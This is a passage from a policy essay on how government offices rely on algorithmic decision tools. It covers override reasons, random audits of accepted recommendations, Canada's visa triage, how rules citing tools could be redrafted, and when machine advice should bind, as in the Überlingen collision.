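The Home Office's IPIC tool asks caseworkers for a reason only when they reject a recommendation. An office could remove this imbalance by asking for a reason either way. Accepting a recommendation would then take as much work as rejecting it, and a caseworker later blamed for rejecting one could point out that colleagues who accepted had given reasons too.

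Nobody seems to have tested this change on officials, and it could easily produce stock phrases. The Home Office's tagging tool already filled in a sentence stating that it had considered proportionality. A question about the file's contents, such as which document best supports the decision, would be harder to answer without reading the file.

Scrutiny can also make people rely on AI too little. In the experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers who knew that a personnel specialist would evaluate them relied on AI less when the specialist could see how much they relied on it. To reproduce this drop, the researchers had to overrule 14% of the recommendations that workers had accepted when the specialist could not see their reliance. If the tool is good, rejecting more of its advice will cause some mistakes. Staff who must explain every agreement might react the same way, especially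 if they think managers will see agreement as laziness.

Green mentions requiring written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides as possible improvements that need evaluation. He is concerned with bad overrides, such as when judges detain people whom the tool would release. These requirements can prevent bad overrides but also discourage good ones, so an office needs to know which kind is more common before it decides who must meet them.

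### Auditing a sample of agreements

Offices tend to examine refusals because they stand out, so they may never review a recommendation that an official wrongly accepted. To find such errors, an office can randomly sample accepted recommendations and have another official decide those cases from the file, without seeing the tool's output or the first decision.

A small sample can reveal a problem. If 5% of accepted recommendations are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. Estimating the error rate takes a larger sample, because finding three errors in 60 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 14%.

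US insurance regulators' power to challenge ratings is similar to a random audit of AI advice, except that their analysts pick ratings that look too generous. That power is too new to have a record, so the benefit of audits for AI tools is inferred from how sampling works. An audit will miss errors if the second official relies on the same misleading records as the tool. It also won't protect an office if managers ignore the result.

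### Canada's visa triage

Canada's immigration department went further and hid its tool's analysis from the officers who decide. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the department's impact assessment of the system, which handles visitor visa applications from abroad. The system uses a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to group applications by complexity. For some simple applications, it also decides that the applicant is eligible. An officer then checks for other reasons to refuse entry, such as a security concern, and may reconsider eligibility. Only officers refuse applications, and they do so without knowing the sorting rules or what the system concluded about the applicant.

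An officer who hasn't seen the tool's analysis can't defer to it or get into trouble for departing from it. By design, the tool can settle eligibility in the applicant's favour but not against them, so its errors are more likely to let in an applicant who should have failed than to turn away one who should have passed.

However, officers may still be able to guess the tool's result. If the tool approves the easy cases, a file that arrives with eligibility undecided is one it didn't approve. An officer who sees mostly such files might also come to regard refusal as normal. Both effects are inferences, because the assessment contains no test of how officers respond. Hiding the analysis also prevents officers from reporting faulty rules, since they never see them. The department has to find such faults through its own monitoring and bias tests, and many of the documents are not public.

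Das and colleagues mainly criticise how the arrangement affects applicants. The government rated the system's impact as moderate, and its effect on people's rights as "little to no impact". Only nine of the assessment's 65 questions about risk invited a long answer. The researchers also read online discussions in which applicants used one another's refusals to try to work out how much money or property would be enough. One described a friend who had reported C$1,500 for a four-hour stopover and was refused for insufficient funds. Others had missed, or feared missing, family events while they waited. The system speeds up simple applications but may do little for complicated ones.

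These posts show that hiding a score from officers doesn't help applicants understand the result. They aren't enough to establish that the tool caused the delays or refusals, and people with bad experiences are probably more likely to post.

Since 2018 the department has also used Chinook, a spreadsheet program that condenses applications so that officers can decide faster. Immigration lawyers complained that officers relied on the summaries and sent generic refusals. The department replies that Chinook is not AI and makes no decisions. But even an officer who never sees the triage result may decide from a summary that omits the most important page of the application.

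### Changing the rule or the contract

Workflow changes can't help when the rule itself attaches a consequence to the advice. A bank analyst who records an independent opinion of a bond before looking at its rating still has to apply the Basel table. The drafters of such a rule have to change it, and they can learn from ninety years of experience with ratings. Few rules have cited AI tools for long, so the drafting lessons for AI that follow are inferences.

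Drafters can name a standard instead of a product. A bail statute might accept any tool whose error rate, measured on local defendants, stays below a stated limit. The supplier then has to keep meeting the limit and doesn't gain a captive market by being named in the law. The SEC's early test for recognising rating agencies looked like a standard too, but it favoured established agencies. The definitions that replaced ratings after section 939A were open to newcomers but vague. A standard for AI therefore needs a figure that someone other than the supplier can measure.

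A rule that accepts several sources makes each one less powerful, but it also lets people shop for the most favorable result. In the earlier rating example, the issuer gained by publishing the highest of three honest ratings. If a rule had required all three and used the middle one, the average error would have been zero. An office with several AI tools should likewise decide in advance how to combine their outputs. It could also send cases to a person when the tools disagree, though with two models like those in the admissions experiment, that could mean sending most of the files. Tools trained on the same records may share the same mistake, much as the large agencies all overrated mortgage securities.

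A reference to an AI tool can carry an expiry date, so that it lapses unless someone renews it. This addresses the inertia that kept credit ratings in rules for decades. It also suits AI because models change quickly. A reviewer of Canada's triage system endorsed retraining it every three months, so a law that approved the tool once could soon be relying on a different model. But deadlines have a poor record with ratings. Neither the SEC's temporary relief for Ford's finance company nor the EU's 2020 target for removing ratings held. An expiry date is more likely to work if the office has to test an alternative before then.

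Consequences that increase in steps reduce cliff effects. Harbour, the invented company with the rating trigger, had to find $1 billion when its rating fell one notch from AA− to A+. If its contracts had instead required another $0.5 billion for each notch down to BBB+, the first downgrade would have left it with $2 billion in cash instead of $1.5 billion. A fall to BBB+ would still have required the same $2 billion in total, so smaller steps would have given Harbour more time without removing the danger. Smaller steps also spread the incentive to inflate ratings across more notches, as the insurance regulators' twenty classes did.

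Poland could have reduced support gradually as people's scores rose, instead of ending nearly all training at 60 points. This is harder for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a visa. In those cases the office can vary the procedure instead, for example by giving files near the cut-off to a second official.

Each of these changes depends on having someone who can judge a case without the tool. Financial supervisors had relied on other people's grades for decades and couldn't acquire that ability quickly. A law that permits an AI tool could require the office to employ enough trained reviewers and have them decide some cases unaided, so that they keep the skill that the Polish colonoscopy doctors seem to have partly lost. The likely weakness is funding, because if an office bought the tool to employ fewer people, its budget for reviewers will be an obvious target when savings fall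 short.

### When advice should bind

Sometimes people should follow a machine's advice even when they disagree. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane approached each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the passenger jet's crew to descend. Seconds later, the jet's collision-avoidance system signalled them to climb, and the cargo plane's signalled its crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed their system, so both planes descended. They collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on the two planes.

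International rules were not clear enough about whether pilots should follow the onboard collision-avoidance system or the air traffic controller when the two conflicted. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, then changed the rules to require pilots to follow the system unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Aviation rules still call the system's instruction a "resolution advisory", although it now overrides the controller's instruction.

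Several conditions justified this. The crew had only seconds to act, too little time to consult the controller. The system did one narrow job, which engineers could test on large numbers of recorded and simulated encounters. Responsibility was also clear, because a controller who hears that a crew is following an advisory stops directing that aircraft until the crew reports that the danger is over. The two planes' systems also coordinate, so that one signals a climb and the other a descent. A pilot who follows a hunch instead can therefore undo the other pilot's correct response.

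Automatic emergency braking in cars comes close to meeting these conditions. It must act within a fraction of a second, too quickly for a driver to approve each stop, and engineers can test it on a track. Blocking a suspicious card payment is another plausible case, since the bank must respond within seconds and can later compare its decisions with confirmed fraud. Responsibility is clear only if the bank answers for its mistakes and the customer can quickly get the card working again.

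Green accepts decisions made mainly by algorithms when the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, and he adds that too much human involvement could make the results worse. Calculating a pension from a person's age and contributions might qualify, provided the person can correct the record and appeal. Canada's automatic findings of eligibility have a narrower justification. They bind only in the applicant's favour, and an officer who notices a problem can reopen them.

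Bail, sentencing, hiring and most welfare assessments don't meet the conditions. Officials usually have hours or days, they have to weigh several aims, and they may never learn how a rejected person would have done. It is often unclear whether the official, the office or the supplier is responsible for a mistake. Credit ratings didn't meet the conditions either when regulators made them binding, since an agency can take weeks to rate a bond and regulators did little to test its ratings.

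Organisations can also create their own urgency. AIG had to find billions of dollars within days of its downgrade because its contracts required it. An office that allows fifteen seconds for each file has chosen that limit and can extend it, whereas the pilots over Überlingen could not have given themselves more time.
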